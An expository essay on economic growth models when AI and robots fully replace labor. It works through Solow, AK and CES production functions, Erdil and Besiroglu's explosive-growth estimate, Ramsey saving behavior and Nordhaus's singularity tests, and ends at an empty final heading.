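# Economic growth when capital fully replaces labor and reproduces itself

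## How growth models treat capital, labor and technology

Growth theory studies how an economy's output changes over decades. Its standard models trace output to capital, labor and technology. Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment that people have produced. Labor is the work people do, and technology is the knowledge of how to turn capital and labor into goods. A country can use part of this year's output to build more machines for next year, but it has no comparable way to build workers. In the standard models, investment alone therefore cannot raise living standards forever.

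In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that artificial intelligence would soon replace all human labor. That did not happen, but economists have modeled how an economy would grow if machines did all the work. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) surveys these models. In some, growth slows down; in others, it settles at a permanently higher rate, or output becomes infinite at a finite date. The results differ because of a handful of assumptions about production, most of which also appear in the ordinary model of an economy with human workers.

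### Production functions and income shares

A production function is a formula that gives output, Y, from the quantities of inputs. The usual inputs are capital, K, and labor, L, and a common choice of formula is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Economists call a function of this form Cobb-Douglas. If K is 8 and L is 1, output is 2. Output is a flow, measured per year, while capital is a stock. The American economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), imagined an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital. Capital and output are then measured in the same unit, and investing means installing some of the good as capital instead of consuming it.

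The formula has constant returns to scale, which means doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek picture this as doubling the earth, with all its labor and capital. Solow said the assumption rules out a scarce input that nobody can increase, such as land. With land fixed, doubling machines and workers would produce less than twice the output.

Doubling only one input raises output much less. If L stays the same and K doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent. The next doubling of K adds another 26 percent but takes twice as many new machines. This pattern is called diminishing returns. In a workshop with ten people and ten lathes, an eleventh lathe helps a little when another breaks down, but a thirtieth sits unused most of the time.

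The marginal product of an input is the extra output per unit of a small increase in that input. With K at 8 and L at 1, the marginal product of capital is 1/12 and that of labor is 4/3. If K rises to 16, the marginal product of capital falls to about 1/19, while that of labor rises to 1.68 because each worker has more equipment.

In a competitive market, wages move toward the marginal product of labor, because a firm that paid workers less than they add to output would lose them to a firm that offered more. Rents on machines move toward the marginal product of capital for the same reason. In the example, 8 units of capital earn 1/12 each, or 2/3 in total, and labor earns 4/3, which together equal the whole output of 2. The capital share is one third and the labor share two thirds, close to the long-run figures for rich countries. This result requires competition and constant returns, and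 economists usually also assume that everyone has a job. Trammell and Korinek caution that a collapse in wages in a model may correspond to mass unemployment in the real world.

A production function also has an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. For left and right shoes, σ is zero, because nobody wants more left shoes per right shoe however cheap left shoes become. If two inputs are interchangeable, σ is infinite, because buyers switch entirely to whichever costs less. The Cobb-Douglas function has a σ of exactly one. When machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1 percent more machines per worker. The changes in price and quantity offset each other, so the shares of income going to capital and labor stay the same.

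Representing a whole economy with one quantity of capital, K, and one of labor, L, is crude, and economists have argued over it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that it groups barristers with bricklayers and bulldozers with bridges, which makes it poorly suited to a world where labor is unnecessary and capital reproduces itself. Solow had doubts too, but in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), he argued that macroeconomics cannot do without aggregates of some kind. The simplification is good enough for seeing which assumption drives which result, but Binder's objection has more force when the aim is to measure how fast a real industrial base could copy itself.

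### Why growth from investment stops

Let s be the saving rate, the share of output that goes into new capital, and let δ be the depreciation rate, the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. Capital then follows the accumulation equation:

change in K per year = sY − δK

Binder puts consumption at about four-fifths of output today, so a saving rate s of 0.2 is realistic. If δ is 0.05, labor stays at 1 and technology doesn't change, the equation gives the following.

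| Capital | Output | New investment | Wear | Net change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.52 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

Wear rises in proportion to capital, but output and investment rise more slowly because of diminishing returns. Investment (0.2 × K^(1/3)) equals wear (0.05 × K) when K^(2/3) = 4, which gives a capital stock K of 8 and output Y of 2. At that point every new machine replaces a worn-out one, and growth stops. An economy that starts with more capital shrinks back to this level.

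Saving more raises the level at which output stops growing, but growth still stops. At a saving rate of 0.4, output levels off at 2.83 instead of 2, a one-time gain of 41 percent spread over decades. Even an economy that invested its entire output would stop growing once its capital stock reached about 89 and its output 4.47, because replacing worn-out machines would then take all of that output.

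In Solow's model, the long-run growth rate of output per worker does not depend on the saving rate. This result was surprising in the 1950s because the growth theory of the time, which came from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, implied that a country with spare workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow recalled in his 1987 lecture that this recipe had seemed implausible to him, though he could no longer say exactly why.

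More workers do not raise living standards either. If the labor force doubles and capital eventually doubles with it, constant returns to scale mean that output doubles too, so output per person returns to its original level.

Technology can enter the production function as Y = K^(1/3) × (BL)^(2/3), where B is labor-augmenting technology, meaning that when B doubles, each worker counts as two. If B rises by 2 percent a year and the population is constant, effective labor BL also rises by 2 percent a year. Capital can then grow at the same pace without running into diminishing returns, because effective labor grows with it. Output and output per person also grow by 2 percent a year. Economists call such technology exogenous when a model takes its growth as given and doesn't explain the research behind it.

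The historical record fits this picture fairly well. US output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the rise to technical change in the broadest sense, including better education, and only an eighth to more capital per worker. Edward Denison, using later data and a finer breakdown, attributed 12 percent of the growth in US business output from 1929 to 1982 to capital. Both calculations assume that market prices roughly reflect marginal products, and Solow cautioned that they offer only a qualitative truth and some guide to orders of magnitude. In a revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) estimate that labor-augmenting technology in developed countries has grown about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

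One objection to giving capital a small role is that new technology often arrives inside new equipment, so a country that invests little may also be slow to modernize. Solow built a model of this effect in the late 1950s, but Denison concluded that it explained nothing extra. Edward Wolff later compared seven large countries from 1880 to 1979 and found that those that invested fastest also had the fastest technical progress, though Solow conceded that the technical progress might have caused the investment. If the objection is right, investment matters more over a decade or two than the basic model implies, but the long-run growth rate would still depend on technology.

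### Exponential, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

Growth rates written as plain decimals are continuous rates. At a continuous rate of g per year, output grows at every instant in proportion to its current size, so it multiplies by e^g over a year, where e is about 2.718, and doubles in 0.693/g years. The gap between the continuous rate and the annual percentage increase is negligible at ordinary speeds but widens as growth speeds up. A rate of 0.02 per year is 2.02 percent a year, and output doubles every 35 years. A rate of 0.56 per year is about 75 percent a year, because output added early in the year leads to further growth later in the year, and output doubles in 1.2 years.

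Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of faster-than-exponential growth. In a Type I explosion, which can be called "accelerating growth," the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called "hyperbolic growth" because output follows a hyperbola in the simplest case.

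The table compares these paths with the Solow economy from the previous example, starting from a capital stock of 1. All four economies begin with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 0.05 per year. The growth rate stays at 0.05 in the exponential column, itself grows at 0.05 per year in the accelerating column, and is always 0.05 times current output in the hyperbolic column.

| Year | Solow economy, fixed technology | Exponential | Accelerating (Type I) | Hyperbolic (Type II) |
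|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 1.48 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 1.55 | 2.59 | 4.88 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 2.72 | 5.58 | infinite |
| 40 | 1.79 | 7.39 | 595 | none |

After ten years, output in the accelerating and hyperbolic economies is still within 5 percent, too close to tell with confidence which is which from output alone. By year 20, output in the accelerating economy reaches 5.58, while output in the hyperbolic economy grows without limit. The hyperbolic economy doubles in 10 years, then in 5, then in 2.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years.

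A single equation covers two of the cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of feedback in AI development, starts from the form

rate of change of Y = k × Y^p

where k is a constant. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, even slightly, growth is hyperbolic, and the infinite date arrives after 1/((p − 1) × starting growth rate) years. With p at 2 and a starting rate of 0.05 that is the 20 years of the table. With p at 1.1 it is 200 years, so the word "hyperbolic" on its own says little about how soon anything dramatic happens. Accelerating growth of the kind in the table falls in the narrow gap between p = 1 and everything above it. Ord shows that it appears, for example, when the rate of change is proportional to Y times its own logarithm.

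Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. The useful question is whether a real economy could follow a hyperbolic curve for a while before land, energy or something else limited its growth. Ord similarly notes that a hyperbola can describe a process well over many orders of magnitude and still fail before the date when it reaches infinity.

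The values in the Solow column level off because labor stays at 1 while capital accumulates. Solow recognized that this was an assumption. In a footnote to his 1956 paper, he explained why part of the paper did not conflict with a theorem about balanced growth that he and Paul Samuelson had proved a few years earlier. The theorem applied to economies in which every good helps to produce every other good, but in his model, he wrote, "capital cannot be used to produce labor." That assumption is crucial by the paper's own definition, because the conclusions depend sensitively on it. Binder calls the inability to manufacture workers the critical brake on physical production. Robots and computers that could do everything people do would remove that brake, since an economy could then invest in labor just as it invests in machines.

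## An economy in which output is proportional to capital

When investment can enlarge every input together, none falls behind the others and diminishing returns do not set in. The simplest production function for such an economy is

Y = AK

In what economists call an AK economy, output is proportional to capital. K is the whole stock of reproducible capital, and A, the productivity of capital, is the output each unit yields in a year. If A is 0.5, capital worth 100 dollars produces goods worth 50 dollars a year.

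Capital follows the same accumulation equation as in Solow's model. Investment is sAK and wear is δK, so

change in K per year = sAK − δK = (sA − δ)K

and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ

K does not appear on the right-hand side, so the economy grows at the same rate whatever its size. Output and consumption are fixed multiples of K, so they grow at that rate too. This growth can continue forever even if the level of technology, A, stays constant.

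With A at 1, s at 0.2, δ at 0.05 and a starting capital of 1, the economy adds 0.15 to its capital in the first year, as the Solow economy did. At a capital of 8, where the Solow economy stopped growing, the AK economy produces 8, invests 1.6 and loses 0.4 to wear, so its capital grows by 1.2, which is again 15 percent.

The saving rate now also has a lasting effect on growth. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 more than doubles the example economy's growth rate, from 0.15 to 0.35 per year, because the depreciation rate stays the same. If sA is less than δ, the economy shrinks. With s at 0.2 and δ at 0.05, A must exceed 0.25 for the economy to grow. If people reinvested all output, the growth rate would be A − δ, the von Neumann growth rate of this one-good economy.

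Harrod in 1939 and Domar in 1946 each derived a version of the formula, in which growth equals the saving rate divided by the capital-output ratio K/Y, which is 1/A. Economists used the AK form again in the endogenous growth theory of the 1980s and 1990s, when they tried to explain long-run growth by people's decisions instead of taking technology as given. Paul Romer argued in 1986 that firms learn from one another's investments, so returns to capital might not diminish for the economy as a whole even if they do for each firm. In 1991, Sergio Rebelo counted skills as a kind of capital, which left no fixed input.

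Charles Jones objected in 1995 that investment had risen in many rich countries after the Second World War without a lasting rise in growth. This is strong evidence against the AK economy as a description of countries that need human workers, but much weaker evidence against an economy that doesn't need them, where output is proportional to capital because machines do the work rather than because of spillovers or schooling.

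### Merging robots and machines into one capital stock

Full replacement of labor turns an ordinary production function into an AK economy. Take the Cobb-Douglas form

Y = B × L^α × K^(1−α)

where α is the exponent on labor and B is a constant that now multiplies all of output, not only labor. Let L count artificial workers, each of which does one person's job and costs c dollars to build, and let K, for the moment, be only the ordinary machines and buildings. Human workers belong in L as well, but their number doesn't respond to investment, so over time they become a negligible part of it.

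Since artificial workers and ordinary machines both come out of investment, their value can go into a single total, Z = K + cL. If investors hold a fraction f of this total as artificial workers, then L = fZ/c and K = (1 − f)Z. Substituting these into the production function gives

Y = B × c^(−α) × f^α × (1 − f)^(1−α) × Z

The exponents on Z were α and 1 − α, and they add up to one, so output is proportional to total capital whatever f is. (A fixed input such as land would take part of that exponent and break the proportionality.) The choice of f affects only how productive the total is. Shifting a little capital from machines to workers raises output in proportion to α/f and lowers it in proportion to (1 − α)/(1 − f). The two effects balance when f = α, so the best split puts a share α of all capital into artificial workers. Output per unit of total capital is then

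A = B × α^α × (1 − α)^(1−α) × c^(−α)

The last factor matters most. With α at 0.7, halving the cost of an artificial worker multiplies A by 2^0.7, an increase of about 62 percent. A less than doubles because ordinary machines, which make up the other 30 percent of capital, cost as much as before.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers into this model to find when growth would exceed 30 percent a year. They call growth that fast "explosive"; it is roughly ten times the usual pace. They hold technology constant to see whether cheap artificial workers alone would be enough.

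To find B they use the US economy of 2019, with output of about 20 trillion dollars a year, 70 trillion dollars of capital and 180 million workers. With α at 0.7, these figures fit the production function when B is about 2,337. Multiplying by 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3, which is about 0.54, gives A ≈ 1,262 × c^(−0.7). They neglect depreciation, so growth is simply sA, and it reaches 0.3 per year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

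A saving rate of 0.2 makes the limit about 15,000 dollars per artificial worker.

Their estimate of c is also about 15,000 dollars. It uses Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and the price of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. They assume that the chip costs 30,000 dollars, runs at 40 percent of its peak speed for three years, and uses another 30,000 dollars of energy. On those figures, one chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so a brain's worth of chips costs about 19,000 dollars, close to their rounded estimate. Counting energy as part of the investment raises the cost to about 37,500 dollars.

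So the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and modest changes move growth above or below it. The table shows how much c matters, using the same B and α but also subtracting depreciation of 0.05 per year.

| Cost of an artificial worker | What the cost stands for | A | Growth rate, s = 0.2 | Growth rate, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | brain ten times as demanding | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
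| $115,000 | $15,000 of computing plus a $100,000 robot | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| $37,500 | energy bill included | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| $15,000 | central estimate | 1.51 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| $1,500 | computing ten times cheaper | 7.59 | 1.47 | 2.98 |

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices at the high end of Carlsmith's range. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about 100,000 dollars each, and if every artificial worker needed one, an economy saving a fifth of its output would grow no faster than rich countries do now. Robots could become much cheaper as production expands, but nobody knows by how much.

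When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in 2023, the price of computing was halving about every 2.5 years. If that pace has held, an artificial worker that cost 15,000 dollars then costs about 6,500 now, and A is about 2.7. These figures are extrapolated rather than taken from market prices, and demand pushes prices up. At 15,000 dollars each, an economy investing 4 trillion dollars a year, a fifth of US output, could in principle buy 267 million artificial workers in the first year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world could run perhaps 100 million at most. Buying on that scale would very likely raise chip prices, an effect they acknowledge their calculation ignores.

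Depreciation is a bigger problem for the result than the paper allows. A chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year, which is no longer small relative to a growth rate of 30 percent. If chips make up 70 percent of capital and everything else depreciates at 5 percent a year, average depreciation is about 25 percent, and growth at a saving rate of 20 percent drops to about 5 percent a year. Investors could raise that to about 9 percent by holding fewer chips and more long-lived machines. The paper argues that a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth even with depreciation of 30 percent a year. The arithmetic is right, but the explosive result then depends on a saving rate twice as high.

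Investment also takes time. Chip factories and power stations produce nothing for years after the first spending on them. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment catch up gradually with the amount people want to invest. If the average lag is T years and depreciation is zero, growth in their model satisfies

g × (1 + T × g) = sA

With sA at 0.3, a one-year lag lowers growth from 0.30 to 0.24 and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.21. They call the reduction minor, which is fair if the comparison is with today's 2 percent growth. But a lag reduces growth by a larger proportion in a faster-growing economy. When sA is 1.5, as in the bottom row of the table at a saving rate of 0.2, a two-year lag cuts growth by more than half, to about 0.65.

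Another worry is that adding AI systems, like adding people in Solow's model, may not make anyone richer, because it might produce more of the same goods without producing better ones. The two authors see some truth in this, but they reply that most people consume far less than the wealthiest residents of their own country, and that raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times without any new technology. They do not strongly endorse this calculation, because it simplifies so much, but they treat it as evidence that explosive growth is not unlikely even if research adds nothing.

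### Why the same equation gives 2 percent or 50 percent

Countries today have a capital-output ratio of about 3, so A is about one third. If full automation left A at that level, a saving rate s of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05 would give growth of 0.2/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year, and output would double every 42 years. If artificial workers cost 15,000 dollars each and the saving rate is 0.4, growth is 0.56 per year and output doubles in 15 months. Technology is constant in both cases, and the difference in growth comes entirely from A and s.

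A rises so much in the second case because cheap workers replace expensive equipment. An American worker in 2019 used about 390,000 dollars of capital and produced about 111,000 dollars a year. At the split that maximizes output, an artificial worker costing 15,000 dollars uses about 6,400 dollars of ordinary capital, a sixtieth as much, and produces 32,000 dollars a year. Each dollar of total capital therefore yields 1.51 dollars a year, five times as much as in 2019.

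The very high values of A depend on the Cobb-Douglas function, which has a σ of one and allows unlimited substitution between workers and equipment. It is hard to believe that a warehouse, a refinery or a hospital could run that way. If each artificial worker needed the $390,000 of equipment that a person has now, A would be about 0.28, slightly below its 2019 level, and growth at a saving rate of 0.2 would be about half a percent a year.

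The same numbers imply a fall in wages. Capital earns $1.51 a year per dollar invested, so an artificial worker that costs $15,000 to build rents for about $22,700 a year. No firm would pay a person more than that for the same work. By comparison, the marginal product of labor in the 2019 economy was about $78,000.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that a textbook Solow model with automation added produces explosive growth at innocuous-looking parameter values, because capital that replaces labor no longer runs into diminishing returns. They doubt that the conditions will hold soon, and consider growth of 4 or 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates, since growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles output in 15 years, while 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten.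 Their argument concerns how quickly firms will automate and what people will buy, so someone could accept it in full and still expect an AK economy once machines do all the work. But it does make the growth rates in the table a poor forecast for the 2030s.

### Saving as a choice

So far the saving rate has been based on experience. But how much people save depends on the return they earn, and full automation changes that return a great deal. The usual model of this choice goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save.

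Suppose a household gives up one unit of consumption today and invests it for a year at a return R. Next year it can consume 1 + R units. It values those units less than today's for two reasons. People are impatient, which takes off a rate θ. They will also be richer by then, and an extra unit means less to someone who already has more. The parameter η measures how quickly that value falls. With η at 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit to a quarter. If consumption grows at g, the second reason takes off ηg. When the household can't gain by saving a little more or a little less, the return just covers both, so R = θ + ηg, or

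g = (R − θ)/η

This is the Ramsey rule. Cochrane (2021), in *Low Interest Rates and Government Debt*, calls its first version the most basic economics of interest rates and reports that economists usually put η between one and two.

In an economy with human workers, capital receives only about a third of output. If A is one third, each unit of capital earns a third of A, or 0.11 per year, which leaves 0.06 after depreciation. If θ is 0.02 and η is 2, the rule gives growth of about 2 percent a year, and capital keeps pace with output at a saving rate of about 0.21. These figures are close to what rich countries have experienced.

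If machines do all the work and A stays at one third, all output goes to the owners of capital, so the return rises to A − δ, or 0.28, even though machines are no more productive than before. The rule then gives growth of (0.28 − 0.02)/2, or about 13 percent a year. Since g = sA − δ, this growth requires a saving rate of (g + δ)/A, or about 0.55. If people kept saving a fifth of output, growth would be 1.7 percent a year.

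When A is very large, the saving rate approaches 1/η, or one half in this example. So the jump in saving comes mainly from the rise in capital's share of income, and cheaper artificial workers hardly add to it. If η is 1 instead of 2, growth doubles to 26 percent and people invest 94 percent of output, which is hard to believe. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that saving could also fall, because people who expect to be much richer soon have reason to spend more now. The rule already includes that motive, which grows stronger as η increases.

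Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026) presents a fuller model of automation and saving. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), annual growth in the model reaches 11.7 percent when households choose their saving optimally. With the same path of technology, growth is 2.2 percent if saving stays at 23 percent, the model's US benchmark for 2025. Fernández-Villaverde attributes the rise in saving in the first case mainly to capital's growing share of income, and much of the gap in growth to the extra capital that results.

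The simple AK economy behaves in much the same way. With A at one third, it grows at 13 percent when saving follows the Ramsey rule with η at 2, and at 2.7 percent when the saving rate stays at 0.23. The figures are close partly by luck, since the two models differ in many details, but the mechanism is the same. Technology makes a high return on machines possible, and growth becomes rapid only if people respond by investing much more of their income in machines.

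In Fernández-Villaverde's model, households that spend all they earn cannot respond, and they lose the equivalent of two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption. He estimates that keeping their consumption on trend for a while would cost at most a fifth of GDP.

When safe lending and risky ownership earn different returns, low bond yields do not show that investors expect slow growth. In this model, the yield on ten-year inflation-adjusted bonds jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation arrives, as the Ramsey rule, which assumes a single rate of return, would suggest. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University that reaches the opposite result. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return on shares rises from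 6 percent to over 20 percent, so owning productive capital still pays very well.

### Who saves, and who buys

The Ramsey household earns all the economy's wages and profits, but actual savers differ. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) draws on Nicholas Kaldor's 1955 model, in which wage earners and owners of capital save different fractions of their income. Suppose workers save a tenth of wages and owners save two-fifths of profits. If two-thirds of income goes to labor, the overall saving rate is 0.2. If all income goes to capital, the rate rises to 0.4 without either group changing its habits, and with A at one third, growth rises from 1.7 to 8.3 percent. By the paper's test, automation can sustain itself if saving out of the income from capital and artificial labor covers the investment needed to continue. An AK economy where owners save a fraction s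 of that income passes the test for growth when sA is greater than δ.

Saving could instead fall if it comes mostly from wages. Sachs and colleagues study robots in a model where people work and save while young and live off their savings when old. All saving comes from the wages of the young, so automation that lowers wages also reduces the funds available for building more machines. In the extreme case, an economy could have the technology for AK growth but no one with both the income and the motive to invest. That seems unlikely where companies reinvest their profits and wealthy families leave large bequests, but a high return on capital still doesn't guarantee high saving.

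*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) raises a concern about the opposite situation, in which investment takes so large a share of output that the consumer market shrinks and no longer rewards AI innovation. This is not a barrier to growth in the AK economy with constant technology, because growth there needs no innovation and machine builders buy other machines. The consumer market also shrinks only temporarily. If the saving rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, consumption drops at once from 80 to 60 percent of output, then grows faster than it otherwise would. It overtakes its old path after a little over four years if A is one third, or in less than a year if A is 1.51.

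## How easily capital replaces labor: the elasticity of substitution

Between the Solow economy, where a shortage of workers eventually stops growth, and the AK economy, where it never does, lie economies where machines can take over part of what workers contribute but are more productive with people alongside them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far the replacement can go. To study its effect on growth, economists use a CES production function, in which σ stays the same however much capital accumulates:

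Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As before, A is the productivity of capital and B is labor-augmenting technology. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the Cobb-Douglas function replaces the formula. When σ is above 1, ρ lies between 0 and 1. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, ρ equals 1 and the formula becomes Y = AK + BL.

### Output when capital grows and labor does not

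Take σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The function is then

Y = 1 / (1/(AK) + 1/(BL))

As capital grows, 1/(AK) shrinks toward zero while 1/(BL) stays constant, so output rises toward BL but never exceeds it. The limit is the same for every σ below 1.

For σ above 1, it helps to divide the function by K:

Y/K = A × [1 + (BL/AK)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital grows, BL/AK shrinks toward zero and the bracket shrinks toward 1, so output per unit of capital falls toward A but never below it. Output becomes nearly proportional to capital, as in an AK economy.

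The Cobb-Douglas case lies on the border. Output has no ceiling, but output per unit of capital falls toward zero as capital grows. With an exponent of 0.35 on capital, each doubling of output requires multiplying the capital stock by about seven.

An economy without any workers produces nothing if σ is 1 or less, and produces AK if σ is above 1. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes σ above 1 as the condition that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can completely replace any worker. This condition is weaker than perfect substitution, where replacing the last worker takes no more capital than replacing the first.

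For a worked example, suppose output starts at 1 and capital receives 35 percent of it. In a CES economy the capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ, so (AK)^ρ starts at 0.35 and (BL)^ρ at 0.65. If capital then grows m times larger, output becomes

Y = [0.35 × m^ρ + 0.65]^(1/ρ)

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Capital share with 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
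| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 17 | 84% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.2 | 36 | 98% |

At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.54, and the first tenfold increase in capital brings output within about 5 percent of it. With so many machines per worker, another machine adds almost nothing to output, and capital's share of income falls toward zero. At σ = 2, the income each machine earns falls more slowly than the number of machines grows, so capital's share rises.

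### Why σ above 1 does not guarantee growth

With σ above 1, output per unit of capital falls toward A as capital accumulates, so investment per unit of capital falls toward sA. With labor and technology fixed, capital can grow forever only if sA exceeds δ. This is the AK condition again, but A now measures what a unit of capital produces with almost no labor, which can be far less than it produces today.

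In the σ = 2 example, suppose the starting capital-output ratio is 3, the saving rate is 0.2 and depreciation is 0.05. Output per unit of capital starts at one third, and A is 0.35^2 × 1/3, or 0.041. Multiplying A by the saving rate gives 0.008, well below the depreciation rate of 0.05. Capital grows by 1.7 percent in the first year, then more slowly. Growth stops once capital has risen by 59 percent and output by 19 percent.

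Saving more would delay the end of growth but not prevent it. Even if people invested all output, an A of 0.041 would not cover depreciation of 0.05. With perfect substitutes and the same starting point, A is 0.117, and growth continues forever only if the saving rate is above 43 percent. Machines must therefore be productive relative to what they cost, as well as able to replace people. A robot that can do any job but costs 20 million dollars makes substitution easier without making growth sustainable. At σ = 2 and a saving rate of 0.2, A would have to rise about sixfold, to 0.25, to sustain growth. The artificial workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate give an A of 1.51, well above that level.

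Trammell and Korinek derive a rule for how σ changes long-run growth. Without depreciation, output grows at the smaller of sA and g_B when σ is below 1, and at the larger when σ is above 1. Here sA is the saving rate times the productivity of capital, and g_B is the growth rate of labor-augmenting technology. When σ is below 1, production needs both inputs, so the slower-growing one limits output. That is normally effective labor, because capital can keep up with it as long as people save enough. When σ is above 1, production can rely mostly on either input, so the faster-growing one eventually determines the growth rate.

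With A at one third, s at 0.2 and g_B at 0.02, the rule raises growth from 2 percent to 6.7 percent a year. But subtracting depreciation of 5 percent leaves only 1.7 percent from capital, less than the 2 percent from labor-augmenting technology, so growth stays at 2 percent.

The rule also keeps A the same while σ changes, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the worked example with a capital-output ratio of 3, A is 0.95 at σ = 0.5. Raising σ to 2 without touching A or B would make output jump to 8.6 times its previous level overnight. If output instead starts from its actual level, A has to be 0.041, and the faster growth disappears. The rule is right about which input sets the pace, but it can't show that easier substitution would speed up growth without separate evidence on how productive machines are alone. (If A keeps rising, sA eventually exceeds any fixed rate and growth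 accelerates.)

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If σ were above 1 and machines were improving quickly, the effects should appear in economic data well before growth became extreme. Nordhaus (2017) looked for such signs in the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

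In his model, labor and "information capital," meaning computers, software and the like, produce a single good. Labor is constant, technical progress makes information capital 10 percent more productive each year, and σ is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. The capital share climbs toward 100 percent, and growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the share passes 80 percent. If σ is below 1, progress in computing eventually stops mattering, however fast it is. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, but people also need things computation can't replace, such as food, and production also needs labor, energy and materials.

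Nordhaus ran six tests on the production side of the economy.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor is above 1 | 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: 0.66 to 1.12, depending on method |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | 1948–2015 | Positive: up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
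| The capital-output ratio is rising ever faster | Since 1960 | Negative: it fell slowly |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012 trend | Positive, though the share of computers and similar equipment fell recently |
| Productivity is surging outside the computer industries, a clue to unmeasured gains in computing | 1987–2014 | Negative: no broad acceleration |

He extended the trends for the two positive tests and found that the capital share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

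He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise measured growth. Across 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012, spending shifted slightly the other way, which lowered annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points. In his model, such a shift could speed up growth but not make it unbounded.

Some of the tests are much more informative than others. Suppose Nordhaus's simulated economy starts with a capital share of 0.35, a capital-output ratio of 3, a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05. Its capital share rises by only about half a percentage point in the first year, the same pace as in the United States after 2000, so that test would not have distinguished an economy heading for a singularity from the actual US economy. Productivity growth would have distinguished them, because the simulated economy grows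 by about 4 percent a year from the start with a constant workforce. Slow productivity growth is therefore the strongest evidence against his model.

Later figures suggest a slower rise in the capital share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that the US labor share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. Nordhaus counts all other income as capital income. By that definition, the capital share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent only around 2150. In eleven other industrialized countries, the labor share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. These data end before generative AI came into wide use, so they can't show its effects.

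Coefficient Giving accepts the missing signs as a reason to doubt growth above 30 percent a year within the next couple of decades, but thinks they are weak evidence about what happens after that. This seems fair, because Nordhaus's tests would detect a gradual approach to such growth, in which a constant σ above 1 slowly shifts production toward capital. They would give much less warning if a new kind of machine changed σ itself.

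### What researchers have measured

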